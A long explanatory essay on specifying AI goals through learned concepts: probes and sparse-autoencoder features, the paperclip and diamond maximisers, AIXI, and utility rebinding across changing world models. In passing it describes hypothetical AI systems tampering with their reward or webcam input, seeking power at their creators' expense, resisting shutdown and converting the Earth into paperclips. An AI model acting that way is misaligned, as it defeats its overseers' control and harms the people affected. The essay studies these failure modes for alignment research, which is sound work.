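# Whether a capable AI must have a concept of paperclips, and what that means for specifying its goals

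## What it means for a system to represent a concept

Goal specification is the part of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend) that deals with setting what a system pursues. A designer can write a formula, train the system on examples, or refer to a concept the system has already learned. A system that copes well with the world presumably sorts its experience into categories, some of which may match human ones. The designer could then tie the objective to one of those categories without defining it.

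Paperclips are the standard example. Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory well, forecasting demand, ordering wire, tuning the bending machines and discarding defective clips. The owners want as many paperclips as possible, but every definition they draft either includes hairpins or excludes plastic paperclips. Does the AI have something inside it that means "paperclip", and could the owners tell it to pursue that instead of a written definition?

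*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, says that a machine whose objective is the number of paperclips in the world must have paperclips in its world model. The world model is whatever in the machine predicts how the world changes. According to the essay, researchers largely don't know what it would take for a model to represent paperclips at all, let alone to keep representing them as the model changes.

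### Networks, probes and features

A concept here means an internal category that a system uses both to classify things and to predict what it has not yet observed about them. For example, a machine that classifies an object as a paperclip from its outline can predict that a magnet will lift it and that it will hold a few sheets of paper together.

Philosophers disagree about whether a concept has to be something in the head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, while a rival view is that they are abilities, such as telling cats from non-cats and drawing inferences about cats. Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer illustrates the difference. The computer can fairly be described as thinking that it is good to get the queen out early, though nothing in its program has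 that content. On the ability view, the factory AI has the concept of a paperclip once it sorts and predicts well enough, but it may have no internal representation of paperclips that its owners could use to specify its goal.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which process an input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by stored weights, combines the results and passes on a new list. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and nobody assigns a particular part of the network to represent paperclips. Researchers can inspect the network's internal activity, meaning the lists of numbers its layers produce for a given input.

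A probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact from a network's internal activity. To build one, a researcher shows the network thousands of pictures, half of them with a paperclip, records the numbers at one layer, and fits a rule (usually a weighted sum with a threshold) that classifies each picture as "paperclip" or "no paperclip" from those numbers alone. The researcher then tests the rule on new pictures. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this method to the old philosophical notion of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. A good score can mislead, because a probe on a language model may have memorised which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this weakness and the standard check for it, which is to give the words random labels and see whether the probe learns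 those just as easily.

A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activity that corresponds to something recognisable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes single neurons that respond to city names, date formats and bits of programming code alike, so a concept doesn't always have its own neuron. A likely reason is that the network has more features to represent than it has dimensions. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap, as long as most features are inactive most of the time and a little interference does no harm.

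In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production language model from Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each snapshot of the model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million directions, with fewer than 300 active at a time on average. One direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

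*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word "feature" is ambiguous. It can mean a direction inside the network, which philosophers call the vehicle, or the thing that direction represents, such as a bridge, which they call the content. Finding a vehicle is an engineering job, but working out what it represents is harder.

### Encoded, represented, anchored

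Information about a thing is *encoded* in a system if some procedure can recover it from the system's internal state or behaviour. This condition is easy to meet. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. People navigate using the map's information about the streets, not the ink.

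How easily a system counts as representing a concept depends on what procedure is allowed for extracting it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that an encrypted file holds its original contents only for someone with the key. The signal leaving the retina already contains the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much more processing. If any procedure is allowed, the claim that a system represents a concept becomes nearly empty. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, one can read any algorithm for a task into any large enough network that solves it. They add that proofs which infer internal structure from competent behaviour leave open how the agent represents anything.

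A system *represents* a thing if a distinct internal state stands for it, the system's own processing uses that state, and the state can be mistaken. These conditions follow the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation that Jacqueline Harding drew together in 2023. Geiger and colleagues illustrate them with a small circuit that compares two pairs of pictures. One internal variable registers whether the two faces in the second pair have the same expression. If someone sets that variable to "different" while both faces are smiling, the circuit gives the wrong answer, as one would expect if it had misclassified their expressions.

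Yetman offers a different list of conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. This list doesn't require that the state can be wrong or that the behaviour succeeds. Someone who reads the Toronto map with its directions reversed will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Both lists require that the information be used, which is why the map represents the streets and not the ink. The earlier list's error condition is worth keeping for goal specification, because if a state cannot be wrong about paperclips, anything that triggers it counts as a paperclip.

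The information a neural network encodes can differ widely from the information it uses, as several studies have shown. In the synthetic tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties with high accuracy even though the task didn't require them. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) covers networks that process strings of balanced brackets, where the right answers are fully known. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, but deleting the directions they relied on had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour. Networks can also use information that a probe can barely recover. In the object-counting image models of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), some middle-layer states influenced the answer although a probe could recover little about the count from them. The same models had some final-layer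 states that gave a probe an accurate count but had no influence on the answer.

So a probe alone cannot establish representation; researchers also have to change the state and see how the model behaves. Templeton and colleagues forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature for errors in computer code gave a cleaner result. Turning it up made the model invent an error message for a correct program, and turning it down made the model predict the output a faulty program would have given without its fault. In both cases the altered state misrepresented the program and the model's behaviour followed that state, which is roughly what the definition requires.

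An objective is *anchored* to a concept if what the system pursues depends on that concept and not on something that merely tends to accompany it. Suppose a worker in the same factory is paid by the weight of the bin at the end of the shift. The worker knows what a paperclip is and uses that knowledge to sort good stock from bad, but the same weight of nails would earn the same pay. The worker represents the concept of a paperclip, but the worker's objective is anchored to weight. Williams and colleagues draw a related distinction between believing that the house is on fire and intending to bring that about, which have the same content but play very different roles. They note that whether and how AI systems realise this distinction internally is under-investigated.

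### Paperclip, or paperclip-or-hairpin

Suppose the owners find a state that the AI uses and that is active for paperclips, but also for certain hairpins seen from above. The state could mean "paperclip", so that its activation for those hairpins is an error, or it could mean "paperclip or hairpin from above", so that there is no error.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logician's word for an either-or. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. If a mental state is about dogs because dogs cause it, and a fox in bad light also causes it, then by the same reasoning the state is about "either a dog or a fox in bad light". Philosophers have offered several replies, but none is generally accepted. One is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, but then the state might just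 as well mean "dog in good light". Others appeal to functions that evolution or learning has given the state, or to the way one causal link depends on another.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that correlation with the world, however strong, cannot determine what a state represents. They argue that this depends on the state's function, meaning how the rest of the system uses it and what it has come to do through learning. Baker and colleagues give the example of people often seeing faces in electrical outlets. If correlation alone determined what the brain's face-responsive state represents, it would represent faces-or-outlets. If we assume instead that the state's function is to identify other humans, then responding to an outlet is an error.

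Training gives a network's states something like a function, because it keeps the ones that worked. But if no hairpin appeared during training, "paperclip" and "paperclip or hairpin" would have worked equally well, so the training history doesn't help the system's owners tell which of the two a state represents.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature has a milder version of the same problem. Its strongest responses are nearly all to the bridge, but it also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues list several possible explanations, including low confidence that the bridge is present, a category with central and marginal members, and flaws in their own method. This ambiguity is a nuisance for a researcher describing the model, but it matters more when a system optimises for whatever activates its paperclip state. If hairpins also activate that state and are cheaper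 to make, the system will make hairpins, even though its objective is correctly tied to the concept it has.

### When a category pays for itself

All of this assumes that the category exists. Must it? A calculation with invented numbers gives a feel for the answer.

Suppose every object has 100 yes/no properties, each equally likely to be yes or no. Describing an object without categories takes 100 bits, one per property. Suppose also that one object in a million is a paperclip, and that each property of a paperclip matches a prototype (a stored list of typical values) 90% of the time. An efficient code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an event of probability $p$, so a property that matches the prototype takes 0.15 bits and one that doesn't takes 3.3. A typical paperclip has 90 matches and 10 mismatches, so describing its properties using the prototype takes about 47 bits.

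Labeling objects also takes bits. If one object in a million is a paperclip, marking it as one takes 20 bits, and marking the million others as "not a paperclip" takes 1.4 bits in total. With these included, each paperclip takes about 68 bits instead of 100, a saving of 32. Storing the prototype takes 100 bits once, so the category saves bits overall from the fourth paperclip on.

Other numbers give other verdicts:

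| Properties | Match with prototype | Paperclips | Bits without category | Bits with category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 68 |
| 100 | 75% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 103 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 in 2 | 10 | 7 |

When paperclips are this rare and share only ten properties, having a category for them never shortens the system's descriptions, however many it encounters, because identifying an object as a paperclip takes more bits than describing its properties individually. On a factory floor where every second object is a paperclip, the same ten properties are enough to make the category useful. So whether a capable system "must" have the concept depends on how often paperclips occur and how many of their properties occur together.

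Frequency matters in real networks too, or at least affects what researchers can find in them. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that the rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary they needed. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would need a dictionary of around a billion live features. They could not tell how much of this pattern came from the model and how much from the autoencoder, which had trained on similar text.

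A model may know about something even when the dictionary has no feature for it. The model could name every London borough, yet even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A larger dictionary might have included the rest, or the model may represent them by combining more general features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. A network could represent paperclips in the same way, by combining "stationery" and "bent wire". This would do little harm to the network's abilities, but its owners would have no single internal state to refer to when specifying its goal.

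The calculation also assumed that the system must describe every property of every object, but few systems need to. Baker and colleagues note that a rat looking for food in a maze has no use for the texture of the walls until it wants to climb out. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes a similar point about the pawn in chess, a category nobody would think to invent before the game existed, though the essay also considers the hypothesis that some categories are natural enough for almost any mind to find. A factory AI that only has to keep a bin at its target weight can manage by tracking how much wire goes in and how many kilograms come out. It needs something closer to the concept "paperclip" when it has to answer a customer who complains that the clips tear the paper.

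## Goals written over a fixed model of the world, to 2015

In the 2000s, researchers who worried about very capable AI mostly pictured a machine whose designer writes its goal in advance as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. The machine takes the action with the highest expected number given its beliefs. The rule has to refer to something, and the obvious candidates are the items in the machine's model of the world. The utility function can count paperclips if the model contains them, but this stops working if the model changes and no longer has such an item.

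The paperclip example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which imagines a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses it to illustrate that such a machine need not share human motives. Later, the paper describes how a mistake by well-meaning programmers in designing the goal system could lead the machine to turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

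Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had used the same example on a mailing list a few months before Bostrom presented the paper. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky gives the machine's utility function as the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. According to LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, many readers thought the example was about humans giving a machine the wrong goal, but Yudkowsky later said it was about a machine whose internal processes settle on an arbitrary goal that nobody gave it. On both readings, the machine has an accurate concept of a paperclip.

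Bostrom also argues that a goal of this kind would be stable. A machine with top goal X will not rationally change itself to pursue Y, because doing so would make X less likely. He therefore recommends building machines with one clearly identified top goal. But the argument only covers deliberate changes of goal, and a machine could learn something about the world that leaves X undefined.

### AIXI, an agent with no list of objects

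AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known mathematical model of an agent that maximises a given quantity. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that acts in cycles. In each cycle it sends an output and receives an observation and a number called the reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

AIXI doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could turn its outputs into its inputs. It discards any program that would have produced inputs other than those it has received. Each remaining program $q$ gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than its rival gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then chooses the action

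$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{p\ \text{starting with}\ a}\ \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V^{pq}$$

where $p$ is a plan consistent with what the agent has done so far, and $V^{pq}$ is the total future reward if the agent follows plan $p$ and program $q$ is the environment.

AIXI is uncomputable, so no one can run it. Hutter's cut-down version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length $l$ that run within time $t$, and needs computing time on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. AIXI is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action leads either to maximum reward forever or to none, and the rewarding action differs between two possible environments, so no agent can do well in both.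 *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that a bad choice of initial weights can keep AIXI from ever converging to the best behaviour.

AIXI can be competent without labelled concepts. Hutter models the agent and its environment as two machines that interact only through shared channels, each with a work tape that the other cannot read. AIXI likewise uses only the outputs of its candidate programs. Suppose it has a webcam and one program predicts the picture extremely well. The designer knows that the program's outputs are predictions of pixels. The program's working memory may contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but nothing in AIXI's construction indicates where that model is or what format it is in.

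The program doesn't have to describe the room directly. Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, gives a deliberately extreme example in *Ontology identification problem*. A successful program might simulate a large universe, find an advanced civilisation in it, and motivate that civilisation to predict AIXI's inputs. To count the diamonds in AIXI's surroundings, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe and then the thoughts of its inhabitants, which would work only if they had worked out the number. Such a program probably encodes information about diamonds, but the designer has no general procedure for extracting it.

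### Goals about inputs and goals about the world

Hutter put the reward in the input so that humans, as part of the agent's environment, could dictate what counts as good. This also protects the goal from changes in the agent's beliefs about physics, because the input channel stays the same whatever the agent learns. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, acknowledges this advantage but finds the approach unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world, the reward is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may manipulate whatever system produces it. Replacing the reward with pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because AIXI could build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures (Arbital).

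Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because an AIXI that maximises reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense. These utility functions still assign values to histories of actions and inputs. A designer could define the value of a history as the number of paperclips that probably exist given that history, but calculating this number requires a rule for counting paperclips inside the predicting programs, and the designer doesn't have one.

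*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses the problem by defining utility over the model that the agent learns. Its main concern is self-delusion, in which an agent tampers with its own observations instead of changing the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) develops the proposal with a comparison to people watching films, who update a mental model of a make-believe world but not their model of the real one. Formally, the utility $u(h, z)$ depends on the history $h$ of actions and observations and the history $z$ of the learned model's internal states. The designer writes specifications meant to match the relevant objects in that model.

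The 2011 paper acknowledges that the model is unknown when the designer defines the agent. The approach therefore works only if a specification written in advance still identifies the intended object in whatever model the agent later has.

### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, reduces the problem to its simplest form, which is to write a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible, given as much computing power as it needs. He uses diamond instead of paperclips because it can be defined precisely. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the utility function adds up the time each carbon atom spends in that state. This definition leaves no borderline cases like the hairpin, which might or might not count as a paperclip. If the problem is still hard, the difficulty cannot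 come from the complexity of human values.

In the easiest version, the program runs on a sealed computer that physical events cannot affect, and no similar agents exist. This sets aside several problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it models. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Nate Soares on two of them, namely how an agent can infer a universe that contains and computes it, and how it can learn to achieve complex goals there. Two obstacles remain, which Arbital calls unknown substrate and unknown representation.

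*Unknown substrate* means the designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus has six protons, protons are made of quarks, and quarks may be made of something nobody has discovered.

*Unknown representation* means that even a designer who knows physics perfectly may not know where the agent's model represents diamonds. LessWrong's tutorial *ontology identification* describes a programmer who shows the AI graphite and diamonds on a webcam and notes which parts of the AI become active, which is close to what researchers now do with probes. In the example, the AI then revises its representation to save computation, and the programmer has to start again. The tutorial describes both problems as binding the goal to something unknown, which is the territory for unknown substrate and the map for unknown representation.

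Both pages illustrate the substrate problem with an agent called AIXI-atomic. Its hypothetical designers know about atoms but nothing about nuclei or quantum mechanics. To make the agent's hypotheses readable, they require each one to be a simulated universe of classical atoms. Every atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms. A fixed rule converts the simulated light that reaches a simulated webcam into predicted pixels. The designers also ensure that their simulated physics reproduces every phenomenon they have observed so far.

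Now the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. Classical atoms behaving in the expected way would not produce these results, so the straightforward hypotheses fail. The agent cannot switch to quantum physics, because every hypothesis it can consider describes a world made of classical atoms. But classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics, so the simplest remaining hypothesis is probably that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum universe and feeding the results to the agent's webcam.

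On this hypothesis, the agent's surroundings are a simulation and contain no type-6 atoms. The only type-6 atoms are in the outside universe that contains the giant computer, so the agent tries to maximise diamond there. Arbital does not predict what the agent would actually do, but the designers would have no reason to expect any diamonds.

Allowing other hypotheses does not help if the utility function stays the same. Suppose the agent can entertain quantum universes too, but the function returns 0 for all of them because it finds no type-6 atoms. If fundamental carbon atoms exist with probability $p$, and action $a$ would then produce $D(a)$ diamonds on average, the expected utility of $a$ is

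$$(1-p)\cdot 0 + p \cdot D(a).$$

The factor $p$ is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action comes out best. An agent that is 99.9999999% sure, correctly, that it lives in a quantum universe will still choose as if it were certain that it does not.

### Is carbon-14 carbon?

A sensible agent that wanted diamonds would, on learning nuclear physics, conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and keep counting them. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding*, and uses *ontology identification* for the wider problem of keeping a goal directed at the same thing while the agent's representation of the world changes. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that this wider problem is a range of different problems grouped under one name.

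Even when the new model is entirely correct, it may not determine how to rebind the goal. The tutorial uses the example of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is somewhat heavier because its nuclei have eight neutrons instead of six. An agent whose old model had only "carbon" must now decide whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count, and no experiment can settle that. Yudkowsky's definition includes them because it allows any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written that clause.

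Whether carbon-14 counts may seem arbitrary, so both pages also discuss a case that people care about, which is whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense of something whose welfare should matter to us as a person's does. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can get by with dividing the world into people and everything else. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of those parts, including smaller frontal cortexes and apparently some empathy, but no recursive language. Knowing all the facts about chimpanzee brains would not settle the question. A machine that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities has to include or exclude chimpanzees, and either choice is a moral judgement.

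The agent could ask its programmers when it is unsure, but it would then need a definition of "programmer". If that definition mentions carbon atoms, it fails at the same moment as the definition of diamond.

A commenter on Arbital's page disputes the whole set-up, arguing that whatever process taught the agent what a programmer is should work just as well under the new physics. The commenter thinks it even more likely that the agent's beliefs about what the word refers to will adjust along with its other beliefs. The difficulty would then arise only because the toy example is so simple that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, which everyone agrees won't work for real values. Six months later the commenter still considered this a serious objection, and added that Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. The commenter also said that people at MIRI, when pressed, fell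 back on a subtler justification that nobody had worked out in public.

The objection weakens AIXI-atomic as a forecast, since hardly anyone would now build an agent around a hand-written list of atom types. Learned categories were the natural alternative, but the carbon-14 problem applies to them too. If an agent learned "carbon" from examples, those examples don't settle how many neutrons a carbon atom can have.

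### Maps with several levels

AIXI-atomic models everything at the level of atoms, which would take more computation than any real machine could perform. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would probably have a multi-level map of the world. It would reason about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms only when doing chemistry, though it would know that wings are made of atoms. Such an agent might have a high-level concept of diamond as a hard, sparkly material, linked to a lower-level description in terms of carbon bonds. Its goal could refer to the high-level concept. When the agent discovered nuclei, it would need to change only the lower-level description, and it might be able to use the links in the map to work out how.

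According to Arbital, nobody had a formal theory of probability for maps of this kind, even assuming unlimited computing power. Without such a theory, a designer could not write "whatever the sparkly material turns out to be" into a utility function and prove anything about the result. Mathematical guarantees that a concept carries over to a new model came only about a decade later.

Both pages suggest partial measures. A designer could restrict the agent's hypotheses to models that state explicitly what causes what, and then define diamonds as the cause of certain labelled pictures. But the cause of a picture of a diamond could be the light, the diamond, the geological pressure that formed it or the laws of physics, so the agent would need further examples or rules to single out the stone. Alternatively, a program could search the model for an object with the right internal structure, such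 as things bonded to four others of the same kind, each made of six protons, six neutrons and six electrons. The designer could rerun this search after every update to the model, but it works only if the designer can guess in advance how the model will represent these parts.

Changes in how a machine represents the world are a more urgent reason to solve the problem than new physics. According to Arbital, a machine will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they consist of. Either kind of change can leave a hand-written utility function referring to nothing in the machine's model.

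### Translating a goal from one model to another

Arbital's page says there were no candidate formulas for utility rebinding. That is slightly too strong, because de Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), had proposed one in 2011, though only for very small models.

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a table of probabilities $T^x$ gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, $A$, gives the chance of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has an old model, over which its designer wrote a utility function $U$, and a new model that it now believes is more accurate. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average of $U$ under that distribution.

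The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states, and if the models are nearly identical it should match them up almost exactly. To find it, de Blanc adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from the old model to the new one (the notation is loose, since it need not be a true inverse). The agent should be able to predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating its current state into the old model, predicting there and translating back. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. As the paper's text describes the criterion, the two maps should minimise

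$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

Here 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they agree.

The paper's example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that there are actually five places. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best result was this map, in which each column shows how one new place divides among the old ones:

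| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to translate, because the sensors already distinguish the right-hand end from everywhere else. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would have given the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, without anyone having decided whether standing in the middle is half as good.

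Translation also loses some information, because four old places cannot fully describe five new ones. De Blanc calls translation there and back close to perfect in both directions, but an agent that starts in the middle of the five places has only a 28% chance of returning there.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and intractable for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it doesn't handle continuous models or time steps of different sizes. The designer must be able to write out both models as tables, so the method addresses the unknown substrate but not the unknown representation. It also doesn't avoid the value judgement about carbon-14. The criterion ignores the utility function, so if carbon-12 and carbon-14 responded to the agent's actions and affected its sensors in almost the same way, both would map to the old "carbon", whatever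 the owners wanted.

### People who learn physics

De Blanc suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. A common objection to this line of work is that humans do this with hardly any effort. The objection came up again in 2026 in reply to the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which argues that a paperclip maximiser would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and a rough human category of bent wire, and so might lose out to rivals without that burden. One reader replied that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or give up sex after a course in quantum mechanics, even though it drastically changes their picture of the world. On one reading, quantum mechanics replaces a single history of the world with a branching tree of them.

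Another participant answered that whether goals change depends on the shift. Losing belief in an all-powerful, good God can alter what a person lives for, and a new view of what the self is might do the same. On this account, greater intelligence brings more ontological shifts, some of which change goals. The objector replied that the example of the physics students shows a shift alone is not enough to change goals, so if highly intelligent machines did change theirs, something else about their intelligence might be responsible.

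Both examples make sense if people model the world at several levels. A physics course changes the lowest level but leaves paintings and partners in the model, so goals that refer to them survive. Losing faith removes the thing that some goals refer to. Arbital mentions an intermediate case, in which someone learns that reality is only atoms and the void and wonders what room is left for love. Humans evolved desires that respond to particular mental representations, such as the one we have of other people, and a description in terms of atoms doesn't trigger those desires.

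So the physics students are good evidence that a mind can keep a goal through a large change in its understanding of physics, if the goal refers to something the change leaves in place. They don't help a designer whose utility function refers to the lowest level of the physical model, and they are weaker evidence about edge cases, because people rarely pursue a goal far enough to meet one. A machine about to turn a planet into diamond has to decide which isotopes count as carbon, a question that someone buying an engagement ring can ignore.

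## Learned categories and the gap between understanding and wanting, 2013–2016

By the time Yudkowsky set out the diamond problem in 2015, neural networks were already learning categories that nobody had managed to define. Given enough examples, a network with many layers could learn what they had in common. This approach, called deep learning, seemed to let designers avoid writing definitions by hand. In October 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander discussed this possibility in his Slate Star Codex essay *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?*, which he labelled as uninformed speculation. By the "Bostromian paradigm" he meant the view of AIs as strategic agents that maximise goals their programmers have written.

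Alexander starts with image recognition. A network's first layers find edges, its middle layers combine edges into shapes, and its last layers combine shapes into subjects. After seeing black dogs, white dogs, big dogs and little dogs, the network can recognise a new dog, though nobody has given it a list of necessary features. He also mentions a network that sorts pornographic images from safe ones and could "imagine" the most pornographic images possible, which shows that a learned category can serve as a target to search for.

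Such a search may not find what anyone wanted. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that image networks of the time could confidently classify white noise or abstract patterns as real objects. If a designer had told a machine to produce whatever scored highest as a dog, noise might have satisfied the instruction.

### Where the goal would come from

Alexander describes two views of how a categoriser might become part of an agent. On what he calls the engineer's view, the categoriser is one tool among many. A paperclip maximiser might use a neural network to recognise paperclips, but its desire for them would come from a separate component, probably one more like an ordinary program. On the biologist's view, the brain uses similar cells for perceiving and wanting, and wanting evolved from perceiving in small steps. The frontal lobe, which people associate with planning and will, probably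 evolved from areas that handled sensation in fish. Researchers who have built something like a sensory cortex may therefore be close to building something like human motivation.

If the engineer is right, the goal component has a slot for the thing to maximise, and the designer has to connect that slot to the network's paperclip category. If the biologist is right, there may be no such slot, and the designer has to influence what the system comes to want as it learns.

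Alexander finds the biologist's view reassuring, because people want many things at once. An AI that wanted paperclips the way people want sex might make plenty of them without sacrificing everything else. One reader worried that such a system would examine its conflicting desires and reduce them to a single goal. Alexander replied that an AI with human values might foresee this and look for a way to avoid it.

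But his evidence for the biologist's view is weak. Much of it consists of parallels between perception and choice. For example, a grey figure looks white against a dark background, and a mediocre option looks good beside worse ones. A reader who worked on neural networks objected that layers and hierarchies prove little, because decision trees also have them and nobody thinks a decision tree resembles a sensory cortex.

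If categories and motives do grow from the same machinery, a machine might learn morality as a category. Alexander compares this to how children learn "bird". A mother points at a sparrow and a raven and says "bird", perhaps corrects the child about a bat, and the child infers the category. People used this category for thousands of years before Darwin explained what birds are. Alexander argues that children learn "good" and "bad" in much the same way, from how adults react to hitting and sharing, and that an AI could learn them from examples too.

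The usual objection is that an AI might correctly learn that happiness is good and then inject everyone with heroin. Alexander replies that humans don't draw this conclusion, but admits he doesn't know why. The reason may be a quirk of how human brains categorise, or forced heroin may really have little in common with the other things we call good. Another reader objected more simply that the people teaching the AI have some false moral beliefs. A machine that learned from them would be like a child whose mother insists that bats are birds and penguins are not.

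### A paperclip made of a dozen atoms

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that being impressed by human common sense about morality is like drawing the target around the arrow. He said a paperclip maximiser might see humans as lacking commonsense "clippishness" and denying that a tiny configuration of iron atoms is a paperclip "even though it clearly is one". When someone asked what this meant, another reader explained that most people would reject a paperclip-shaped arrangement of a dozen atoms because it can't hold papers together, but a maximiser might use a different definition.

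On this explanation, the boundary of the human category depends on what people use paperclips for. Humans and the maximiser could agree about the position of every atom and classify everything in a stationery cupboard alike. They would disagree only about objects that nobody has had a reason to make, which are the ones a maximiser would make. A one-gram paperclip contains about $10^{22}$ iron atoms, enough for nearly $10^{21}$ paperclips of a dozen atoms each, so a machine whose category includes the tiny ones has no reason to make another ordinary one.

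Alexander replied with his own analogy, in which someone fires a cannon at random and draws a target where the ball lands. The shot shows no skill, but a good way to hit the same target again is to fire the same cannon from the same spot. Likewise, an AI with a human-like motivational system might reproduce human judgements, including the odd ones. Yudkowsky had already doubted that tangled motivations would help, since simple systems usually generalise best from data. Another reader doubted that anyone should want to hit the same target, because human morality can't handle the kind of power an AI might have.

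The cannon would also have to be almost the same. A network that learns from photographs of paperclips, and never has to hold two sheets of paper together, lacks the purpose that rules out tiny paperclips.

### Defining a goal from learned features

Under Yudkowsky's comment, a reader named Lyle Cantor described a proposal for using learned categories, which he attributed to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher known for arguing in 2008 that goal-driven systems will tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. Designers would first build an AI less capable than a human, give it a goal that is easy to specify, and let it learn to a limited extent. They would then treat the features it had learned as an ontology and write a new utility function in terms of them. Cantor asked whether anything was obviously wrong with this plan, and whether deep networks were too opaque for it.

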